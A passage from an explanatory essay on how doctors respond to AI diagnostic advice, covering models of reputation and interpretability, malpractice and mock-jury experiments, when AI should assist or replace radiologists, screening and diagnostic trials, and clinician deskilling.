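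Hiding the reasons changes which diagnosis a radiologist has to give to avoid standing out. It doesn't deceive the evaluator, who draws the correct conclusion whether or not the reasons are hidden.

Li and colleagues' Lemma 3 generalises the example to any case where the doctor's initial diagnosis is negative and the AI's recommendation is positive. In these cases, the less skilled doctor always follows an uninterpretable AI, but she follows an interpretable one only after an attention difference, not after a comprehension difference. Attention differences carry no stigma because even a doctor with perfect comprehension would change her mind on learning she had missed a mass.

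Under Proposition 3, final diagnoses are more accurate on average with the uninterpretable AI whenever $\tau$ is below a cut-off $\bar{\tau}$ between 0 and 1. Less skilled doctors gain more from the AI's better judgement than they lose by not seeing its findings. Skilled doctors only lose, so average accuracy improves only if there aren't too many of them.

Li and colleagues suggest career concerns might explain why employees at the fashion company made worse decisions with the model whose workings they could see. The employees may have overruled it to protect their standing, although they could also have misjudged it.

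### How good the AI has to be

The assumption that a bare verdict persuades a doctor with perfect comprehension is strong. Her only reason to change her diagnosis is that she may have missed the finding that matters. With the skill levels from the earlier example, the odds that she has missed a mass are about 1 to 17 before she hears from the AI. The AI's verdict multiplies those odds by $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the AI's comprehension skill. In that example $a$ was 0.775, so the odds rise to only about 1 to 4 and she would keep her diagnosis.

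For the verdict to persuade her, the AI needs

$$a > 1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\pi)$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of patients with the disease and $\pi$ is her attention skill. In the example $\gamma$ is 24.7% and $\pi$ is 81.9%, so $a$ must be above about 0.94. A more careful radiologist is harder to convince that she has overlooked something. If she notices 95% of findings, $a$ must be above 0.98. If only 0.5% of patients have cancer, as in screening, the AI can misjudge what matters less than once in 1,000 cases, although that figure is so extreme partly because the model's doctor acts only when disease is more likely than not.

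Li and colleagues also assume that the AI never persuades either kind of doctor to drop a positive diagnosis. If the AI's comprehension is 0.95 and the example's other values are unchanged, this assumption requires the less skilled radiologist's comprehension to be between about 0.945 and 0.95. She is then almost as good as the AI, so she gains little by following it. By Li and colleagues' formulas, hiding the reasons leads her to make fewer than two extra correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, while a skilled radiologist makes between nine and ten fewer. Hiding the reasons therefore improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 15% of radiologists are skilled.

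The result is much less fragile if irrelevant findings are rare. In the example, 23% of patients have the irrelevant finding. If only 5% had it, the less skilled radiologist's comprehension could be as low as 0.87. At that level, hiding the reasons would lead her to make about 24 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients and a skilled radiologist to make about four fewer, so it would increase correct diagnoses overall unless more than about 87% of radiologists were skilled. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a real department, so the model shows that hiding reasons could help but gives no grounds for expecting it to.

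The argument also depends on the less skilled doctor being able to copy the skilled one. Li and colleagues note that this copying may fail if a department audits decisions or requires doctors to document them. Only a skilled radiologist could then show that she had good grounds for overruling the AI, so resisting it would become a reliable sign of skill, and hiding the reasons might no longer help.

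For radiology, Li and colleagues suggest that software could report an overall risk score instead of flagging features the doctor has already inspected and dismissed. They also recommend flags for evidence the doctor overlooked. Combining the two in one product could undo the benefit. If the software showed a flag whenever it found something new, everyone could infer from a high score without a flag that the AI had found nothing new, and the doctor would again be embarrassed to follow it.

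### Checking the answer, or not watching

Li and colleagues analyse two other ways of weakening career concerns. One is to tell the evaluator the correct diagnosis afterwards, for example from a biopsy.

Suppose again that 30% of radiologists are skilled and that both kinds keep their diagnosis after a comprehension difference. Suppose also that both kinds face such disagreements equally often, and that the skilled ones are right 99% of the time and the less skilled ones 45%. Without the biopsy, a less skilled radiologist who resists the AI has a reputation of 30%. With it, her reputation rises to about 49% if she was right and falls below 1% if she was wrong, which averages about 22%. The biopsy therefore makes resisting less rewarding, and if she also cares about being right, the smaller reward may no longer justify a probable mistake.

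Li and colleagues prove that revealing the truth never makes diagnoses less accurate when the AI is interpretable. But a radiologist who cares almost entirely about reputation keeps resisting the AI, because 22% is still better than the zero she would get for following it. In that case, hiding the AI's reasons can improve accuracy. A biopsy result is weaker evidence of skill than an audit of her reasoning, because a doctor who was only copying can be right by luck.

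The other remedy is private use, where the evaluator sees only the final diagnosis, and not the AI's recommendation, the doctor's findings or her initial diagnosis. Li and colleagues prove that private use improves accuracy with an interpretable AI in the special case where relevant and irrelevant findings are equally common.

Privacy makes it less harmful for less skilled doctors to imitate skilled ones, though they still have an incentive to do so. Without that incentive, they would diagnose disease more often than skilled doctors, because they would act on both their own judgement and the AI's. To blend in, they have to call some of those patients healthy. If the evaluator sees everything, they wrongly clear patients whose disease only the AI's judgement points to. If the evaluator sees only the final diagnosis, they can instead clear patients whose disease only their own judgement points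 to. They clear the same number of patients, but fewer of them are ill because the AI's judgement is better than theirs.

Privacy has drawbacks that the model leaves out. A hospital can't learn from disagreements that it doesn't record, and patients may want to know about them. Texas already requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

### Does following an AI cost a doctor esteem?

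Li and colleagues assume that doctors lose standing when they visibly defer to an AI. They cite two studies of patients' opinions, Arkes and colleagues (2007) and Shaffer and colleagues (2013), which found that people often view physicians who use computerised decision aids as less capable. Those studies predate modern AI and concern any use of an aid, whereas in the model a doctor loses standing only for changing her diagnosis when the AI has found nothing new.

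Almog's *AI recommendations and non-instrumental image concerns* (2025) is closer to the model. It found that people used an AI less when others could more easily see them relying on it during a disagreement. This supports the model's account of behaviour, but people may be wrong about how harshly others will judge them. In earlier work on tennis, Almog and others measured the harm to umpires when an AI overrules them.

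A disagreement with an AI may also damage a doctor's image before she has responded to it. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) reports that people who had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model thought the doctor lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed with the doctor. If real patients react the same way, a doctor can protect her image by hiding disagreements from them, whichever diagnosis she settles on.

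Other doctors' opinions probably matter more for a career. Some of the best evidence on those opinions comes from malpractice research, and it points the other way.

### How jurors and doctors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI, at least when its advice was unusual. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with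 higher ratings implying less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In Germany, judges appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, so physicians' views matter more there than the public's. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

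| Who judged | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against its advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the physician higher when she had followed the AI, whichever dose she gave. In 2020, going against the AI lowered her rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the unusual dose lowered it by only 0.68. By 2023, the drop among Americans for going against the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points but was still statistically significant for both doses. The drop was significant only for the standard dose among the German public, and only for the unusual dose among German physicians.

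When the advice is unusual, however, a doctor must depart from either standard care or the AI's recommendation. In the newer experiment, the ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice were statistically equivalent in all three groups. Recalling a woman with a suspicious spot on her mammogram is seldom unusual, so an AI's mark on a mammogram probably resembles standard advice, which is risky for doctors to reject.

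The German physicians' ratings give no sign that doctors think less of a colleague for following an AI. But the physicians rated how reasonable a decision was, not the skill of the person who made it. A doctor could think it reasonable for a colleague to defer to the AI and also conclude that the department could manage without that colleague's judgement.

### Missed diagnoses in front of a mock jury

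More recent experiments concern diagnosis itself. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists over a missed brain bleed and a missed chest abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI. The rest learned that the radiologist had used an AI, which had either found the problem or missed it too. Some of them also learned the AI's error rates.

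In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9% did, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). In the other case, a lung cancer that led to the patient's death, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

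Participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. When the radiologist had contradicted the AI, participants who knew its error rate were also less likely to rule against the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. In German breast screening, as many as ten out of eleven alerts may have been false alarms. A juror who knew that would be less inclined to think a radiologist careless for rejecting an alert.

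A follow-up study found that a radiologist can also protect herself by reading a scan twice. According to the summary of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered the case of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% faulted the radiologist if she had read the scan once, and 53% if she had read it twice. That difference of about 22 points exceeds the 17 points that the AI's correct finding added in the earlier study. So a radiologist who disagrees with an AI may be able to make herself safer in court without giving in, by reading the scan again, if she has time, and recording that she did.

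All these experiments begin with a patient who came to harm, so they don't cover the much more common cases in which a radiologist rightly ignores a false alarm and nobody sues. Participants also read short summaries, whereas jurors in a real trial hear opposing expert witnesses, and many real claims settle before reaching a jury. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist so far. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a mark has to act on her fear of what might happen in court, and news reports of mock juries may influence that fear as much as verdicts do.

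### Agreeing without being persuaded

Fear of liability can change a doctor's decision without changing her medical opinion. Suppose a radiologist normally recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 3%, which means she treats a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. On one woman's scan, she studies a spot that the AI has marked, takes the mark fully into account, and puts the chance of cancer at 2.5%. On medical grounds, she wouldn't recall this woman.

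Now suppose that missing a cancer the AI had marked would be 30% worse for her than missing one it hadn't. The 30% is the proportional increase from 56% to 73% in the brain bleed case, so it overstates the effect for anyone who has reasons other than lawsuits to avoid a miss. A miss is then about 42 times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold for recall drops to 2.3%. She recalls the woman, although she still thinks the chance of cancer is 2.5%.

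Her initial diagnosis was negative, the AI's was positive, and her final decision matches the AI's, so a researcher who counts changed diagnoses would conclude that the AI had persuaded her. The high acceptance of alerts in German screening could partly reflect such decisions. Most of the laboratory experiments would miss them, because nobody can sue a doctor over a test case.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury studies, points out in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients bear the consequences. Bernstein worries about more "defensive medicine", scans and tests ordered mainly to avoid lawsuits. A radiologist who suspects cancer when the AI does not can recall the woman at little legal risk, but one who dismisses the AI's mark may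 have to defend that decision years later to people who know there was a tumour.

More agreement with the AI could still help patients where doctors reject too much correct advice, as they did in the ear and Barrett's studies. But fear of liability leads doctors to accept false alarms as well as real findings, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial already accepted too many false alarms. Legal pressure also makes a doctor's agreement less informative. If a radiologist accepts a mark because she is afraid to reject it, a colleague will mistake her agreement with the AI for an independent opinion.

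Some doctors may respond by not consulting the AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues that takes malpractice suits into account and predicts that doctors will use AI least when they are unsure how to treat a patient. A plausible reason is that the AI is most likely to contradict the doctor in uncertain cases, and its advice leaves a record that a lawyer can use.

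In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products that they require doctors to use. At present a developer can sometimes avoid liability by leaving the final decision to the doctor, as one did through its software licence agreement in an Alabama case over a death after heart screening.

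If such a law protected doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who reasonably rejected advice that turned out to be right, agreeing with the AI would become even safer relative to overruling it. Doctors would be freer to act on their own judgement if the law also protected those who documented a second look.

Researchers could measure how much agreement with the AI comes from fear by asking doctors, after they see its advice, how probable the disease is and what they would do about it. Agarwal and colleagues asked their radiologists both questions, but without any threat of a lawsuit. In a version of that experiment, researchers could tell half the doctors that a panel would review any AI finding they had wrongly dismissed. If the warning led them to follow up more patients but didn't change their probabilities, the extra agreement would be compliance rather than persuasion.

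## Assisting the doctor or replacing the doctor

An AI needs to persuade a doctor only if the hospital has left the decision to her. The hospital could instead let the AI decide the case, or give the case to the doctor without showing her the AI's opinion. In the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, the best policy was to leave most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and radiologists seldom saw the AI's prediction. But that result came from a single AI program from 2019, so it may not hold in other settings.

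In Amin and colleagues' model, whether AI assists or replaces the doctor depends mainly on how good the AI is and how much of its information the doctor already has.

### New information minus misuse

They begin by splitting the effect of assistance in two:

$$\text{gain from assistance} = v(A\mid H) - \text{loss from misuse}$$

The first term, $v(A\mid H)$, is how much a perfect reasoner with the doctor's information would gain from also seeing the AI's output. The second term measures how far the doctor's actual decisions fall short of that perfect reasoner's. If the second term is larger, the doctor would do better without the AI. The equation holds for squared error and some related ways of scoring mistakes.

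A program's own test score is weak evidence about the first term. If its developers improve it at recognising things the doctor already sees, the score rises but the doctor gains almost nothing.

Amin and colleagues treat information as a large pool of small clues. The doctor and the AI each have some of the clues, and each forms an estimate by averaging its own. The *overlap*, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. If the AI uses 30 clues and the doctor knows 20 of them, the overlap is two thirds. The doctor in the model knows how reliable she and the AI are, but she treats their opinions as independent, so she counts the 20 shared clues twice. This is signal dependence neglect, one of the two mistakes the radiologists made with the chest X-rays.

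The earlier example of measuring a tumour's width will do as a worked case. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an error, so a higher number means a better measurement. Write $\tau_0$ for the precision of what everyone knows before measuring, $\tau_H$ for the doctor's measurement and $\tau_A$ for the AI's. The expected squared errors are

$$L_{\text{doctor}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{\text{AI}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A},\qquad L_{\text{assisted}}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

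with $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. The assisted doctor would achieve $1/T$ if the two measurements really were independent. The second term is the price of the overlap.

As before, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both equal 1, so the doctor alone has an expected error of 0.5. With an overlap of two thirds, the formulas give these results for three AIs of increasing quality.

| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who sees the AI and double-counts | Perfect combination |
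|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest AI could improve the doctor's performance by 0.017, but she loses 0.024 by misusing it, so she ends up slightly worse off. An AI exactly as good as she is could improve her performance by 0.045, and she loses 0.027 by misusing it, so with its help she does better than either of them alone. The best AI also helps her, but it does better alone than she does with its help.

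In general, seeing the AI helps the doctor only if $\tau_A$ is above $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$, which is 0.67 in this case. The AI alone becomes the best choice once $\tau_A$ passes about 1.11. The pattern depends on the overlap:

- **Below one half**, seeing the AI always helps, however weak it is, because it brings the doctor more new clues than old ones. A good enough AI still does better alone. With an overlap of 25%, it has to be about 2.6 times as precise as the doctor.
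- **Between one half and a cut-off $\bar\lambda$**, a weak AI harms the doctor, a better one helps her, and a better one still should replace her.
- **Above $\bar\lambda$**, showing the doctor the AI's opinion is never the best choice. She should decide alone until the AI is as good as she is, and after that the AI should decide alone.

The cut-off is $\bar\lambda = \tfrac12+\tau_H/\big(2(\tau_0+\tau_H)\big)$, or 75% in the example. It is higher when the doctor's measurement is much more informative than what was already known.

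The doctor in this model makes only one of the radiologists' two mistakes. She gives the AI's measurement the full weight that would be correct if it were independent, whereas the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.26. If she uses that weight in the worked case, the weakest AI no longer does harm. Her expected error is then 0.486, which is better than 0.5 and close to the best possible. The point where the AI should take over barely moves, from 1.11 to about 1.13. The warning about weak AI therefore applies much less to doctors who mostly ignore the AI than to doctors who trust its measurement as if it were independent.

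Nobody seems to have measured $\lambda$ for a real diagnosis, and Amin and colleagues list this as future work. A program reading the same mammogram as a radiologist may pick up faint patterns that no radiologist notices, so the clues they use may overlap less than one would guess from the shared image.

### Why a better AI ends up alone

Amin and colleagues argue that if doctors don't get better at using AI, improvements in AI eventually lead to automation. Their argument depends on the overlap staying roughly constant as the AI improves, which they prove happens if each new version draws more clues at random from the same pool. For example, if the doctor knows two thirds of everything the AI could use, she will know about two thirds of what any particular version uses. A better AI therefore moves the hospital down the table, and in the last row the hospital does better without the doctor.

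There she has less and less to add, but she still counts the clues she shares with the AI twice. If she combined the two measurements perfectly, she would always improve on the AI a little, so accuracy alone would never be a reason to replace her. In the last row, however, the improvement is only from 0.417 to 0.415, and a hospital might reasonably decide not to pay a doctor for so small an improvement.

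Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable" under these conditions, which is too strong even for their own set-up. Their formula lets the AI's precision grow past any threshold, but under their account of where information comes from, the AI can run out of clues. Suppose half of the doctor's information comes from talking to and examining the patient, which the AI can't do, and everything the AI can reach adds up to a precision of 2, a quarter of which the doctor already has. The AI alone would need a precision of about 2.6 to outperform the assisted doctor, but it can't exceed 2. At 2, the assisted doctor has an expected error of 0.31 and the AI alone 0.33, even though she still double-counts the information they share. Giving the AI new sources of information, such as a recording of the consultation, could change this.

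The other way to postpone automation is to reduce the double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what doctors miss instead of what they already know, and designing displays that separate new information from old. For example, a display could first show the findings missing from the doctor's own list.

### When helping people adds almost nothing

A hospital that wants to divide cases between doctors and an AI can't wait for someone to measure $\lambda$. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a method that needs much less information, and a revised version from August 2026 tests it in two fact-checking experiments. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.

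The method depends on one curve, $V(x)$, which measures how often people get a case right after seeing the AI's probability $x$ that the answer is yes. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases where the AI gives a probability of 90%. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone where people do worse than that, and people should decide where they do better. In the cases left to people, the shape of the curve shows whether telling them the AI's probability is worthwhile.

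To estimate the curve, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database that annotators had built from Wikipedia. Participants could look things up, and they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which it made without internet access. When that estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than GPT-4o only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy its answer.

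A second experiment with different participants compared several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its opinion on the rest added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Both mixed policies still beat the AI alone because people decided some cases themselves, with little help from the AI's advice. The AI was unsure about these remaining cases, and an estimate such as 45% gives a person almost no reason to change their mind.

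Using the advice better would have made little difference. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built a statistical rule that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities as well as possible, and it got 75.3% right.

The AI's advice matters more when the AI can't make any decisions itself. The advice raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points over working unaided. A much cruder version, which showed people one of only three probabilities, did just as well, with 72.5% accuracy.

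The fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence, as the radiologists had, but apparently for a different reason. The radiologists had mainly underweighted the AI's evidence. The fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.8 and their own about 1.6, where 1 is correct for each, so their main error was overconfidence. Correcting it would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. If so, information about how good the AI is would address the radiologists' main error but not the fact-checkers'.

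People also put in less effort when the AI's predictions seemed more confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own judgement.

The same curve can predict results with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, got 86.4% of a sample of the statements right when it could search the web. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Showing people Sol's probability and letting them decide everything would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The predictions come from calculations, not a new experiment, and assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The results closely resemble the bottom row of the tumour example.

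This result may not fully carry over to medicine. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which usually fails when people and the AI rely on the same evidence. Among the fact-checkers, people's unaided judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated (between 0.13 and 0.20, after adjusting for whether the statement was true). The judgements of a radiologist and a program looking at the same X-ray are probably more strongly correlated. Still, the chest X-ray experiment points in the same direction, and more strongly, because uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse.

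The experiment also counted every mistake equally. In screening, an AI that is 97% sure a woman is healthy would count as "confident" by the fact-checking standard, but that still leaves a 3% chance of cancer, the threshold above which the radiologist in the earlier example recalls a patient. A hospital would have to decide how confident the AI must be to handle a case alone based on the harm of a missed diagnosis, and most screening programmes would have to require very high confidence.

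### Separate jobs for the AI and the radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar, who works on medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol want radiology to move in this direction. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises their editorial. Radiologists, in Rajpurkar's words, "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", and the two writers think clearer roles would help more than further attempts to make radiologists use advice well. They propose three arrangements:

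- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the relevant background from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital sorts the cases, so that the AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between them. A trauma centre, for example, might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight and the doctor read them first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol also want hospitals to run pilot programmes and publish the results. They suggest that independent bodies certify whether a system works in real clinical routines, which they think the American drug regulator cannot judge.

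Only the third arrangement removes the need for the AI to persuade the doctor, and only in some cases. In the first, an AI that selects background information for a radiologist also influences what she expects to find. If it leaves out an old scan showing that a spot has been there for years, she may call the spot suspicious. She has no AI verdict to disagree with, so this error could be harder to catch than a wrong mark on an image.

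Sorting has a different weakness, in that it makes mistakes harder to notice. When a radiologist and an AI both read a scan, their disagreements alert the hospital to possible mistakes. If the AI clears a scan alone, the hospital learns of a mistake only when the patient comes back ill. A hospital can reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but the sample has to be large if the disease is rare. If the AI missed one cancer per 2,000 women cleared, radiologists would have to read about 20,000 mammograms for the sample to include even ten missed cancers, and they would miss some of those themselves.

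The mix of cases would also change. A radiologist who no longer sees the obviously normal scans would see disease in a far larger share of her cases, and it isn't known whether she would remain as accurate. This question came up in both the chest X-ray calculations and the fact-checking experiment. Only the experiment tested a sorting policy on people, and they weren't doctors.

### Breast screening: one reader or two

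Breast screening has gone further than most of medicine in replacing doctors' work with AI because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. An AI can do one of the readings while a radiologist still does the other.

In a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, Dembrower and colleagues reported in 2023 that one radiologist plus an AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The AI alone would have found 246. Whenever any reader flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI therefore replaced a reader but not the radiologists' decision, so these figures don't show that it could have run the programme.

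The MASAI trial, also Swedish, instead used AI to determine whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software based this on a risk score it gave each mammogram, and that it also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this approach or to a comparison group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

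The trial's main question was whether AI-supported screening would miss more cancers than standard double reading, as measured by *interval cancers*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, and they tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

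| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The lower number of interval cancers could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported rate was at most 20% higher, and it did. The headline of AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* has the direction wrong, but the article noted that MASAI was then the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

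The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the extra 76 therefore probably had counterparts in the other group that were still undetected two years later. Finding such tumours early may save lives, and Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small and invasive without spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused any harm, and two years of follow-up can't show which.

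In MASAI, the software both replaced the second reading for most women and gave radiologists advice on all of them. The trial therefore can't show whether more cancers were found because the marks persuaded radiologists, because second readings went to the women who most needed them, or because radiologists looked harder at mammograms with high scores. A third group, in which the software sorted the mammograms but didn't mark them, would have tested whether what Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found with fact-checkers holds in real screening.

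The 44% saving is also near the limit for this arrangement. Dropping the second reading for everybody would save 50%, so nearly nine in ten women must have had a single reader. To save much more, a programme would have to let the AI clear some women without a radiologist reading their scans, which MASAI didn't test.

### Faster, and no more accurate

Saving a doctor's time can justify using an AI even when it doesn't improve her diagnoses. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the randomised trial ALLIANCE, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that can legally be sold in Europe for medical use. Eighty-two physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three difficult cases from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, and the rest used their usual resources.

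The physicians with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. Their first choice was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the others. The right diagnosis was among their three guesses in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Three cases are too few to say much about rheumatology in general.

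Physicians in both groups of the trial gave a diagnosis before consulting anything, a step that many studies of persuasion lack. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), diagnostic accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among those who used Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used search tools. Without the second group, the first group's improvement would have looked like successful persuasion by the AI, even though doctors could get a similar improvement by looking things up.

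Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, exactly as often as the physicians who used it. That fits the researchers' impression that many physicians relied on it too much, though equal averages don't prove that anyone copied. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, more than their accuracy, which rose from 22% to 33%. If a doctor saves two minutes but also skips a test because she feels sure, the harm to the patient may outweigh the time saved. The trial used written cases, so it couldn't measure this.

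### Leaving the whole work-up to the AI

In all of these studies, someone else had already chosen what information to collect. A doctor in a clinic has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a system, MAI-DxO, to make those choices too. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts. It selects what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests, and more if the results call for them, revising its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

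In an evaluation published in *Science* in October 2026, the researchers turned 304 famously difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Another language model held the case file and revealed a finding only if the doctor or the AI asked for it. Park (2026) writes in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") that MAI-DxO was correct in 83% of cases, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft also estimates that reaching a diagnosis with the system costs between a third and a half as much as with existing systems.

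An earlier *Science* study found a smaller gap in emergency medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

These figures would make it hard to justify having a generalist make the diagnosis and the AI try to talk her out of it. But the comparison favours the AI more than hospital conditions would. As Park notes, the technology site TechCrunch objected that the physicians were generalists, while in practice specialists or whole teams handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the evaluation was a simulation and didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

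The simulation also hides some of the doctor's work. When MAI-DxO asks about the physical examination, the answer comes from a report that a doctor wrote after examining the patient, probably knowing by then which findings were worth recording. The system has shown that it can choose the next question extremely well, but someone still has to examine a real patient and notice signs such as a wince when the abdomen is pressed.

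### What the doctor still has to offer

In the model by Amin and colleagues, a doctor stays useful as long as she has information that the AI can't get, or can't get as cheaply. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history helped the radiologists more than the AI's predictions did, and CheXpert had no access to it. Dr Parker's patient was afraid of bleeding, which no scan would show. This advantage could shrink quickly if hospitals gave AI systems access to records, conversations and bedside monitors. Some of it would remain, because a patient may not tell a machine what she is afraid of, or may not know until a doctor asks.

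Doctors who have the information still need the skill to use it, and that skill can fade. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

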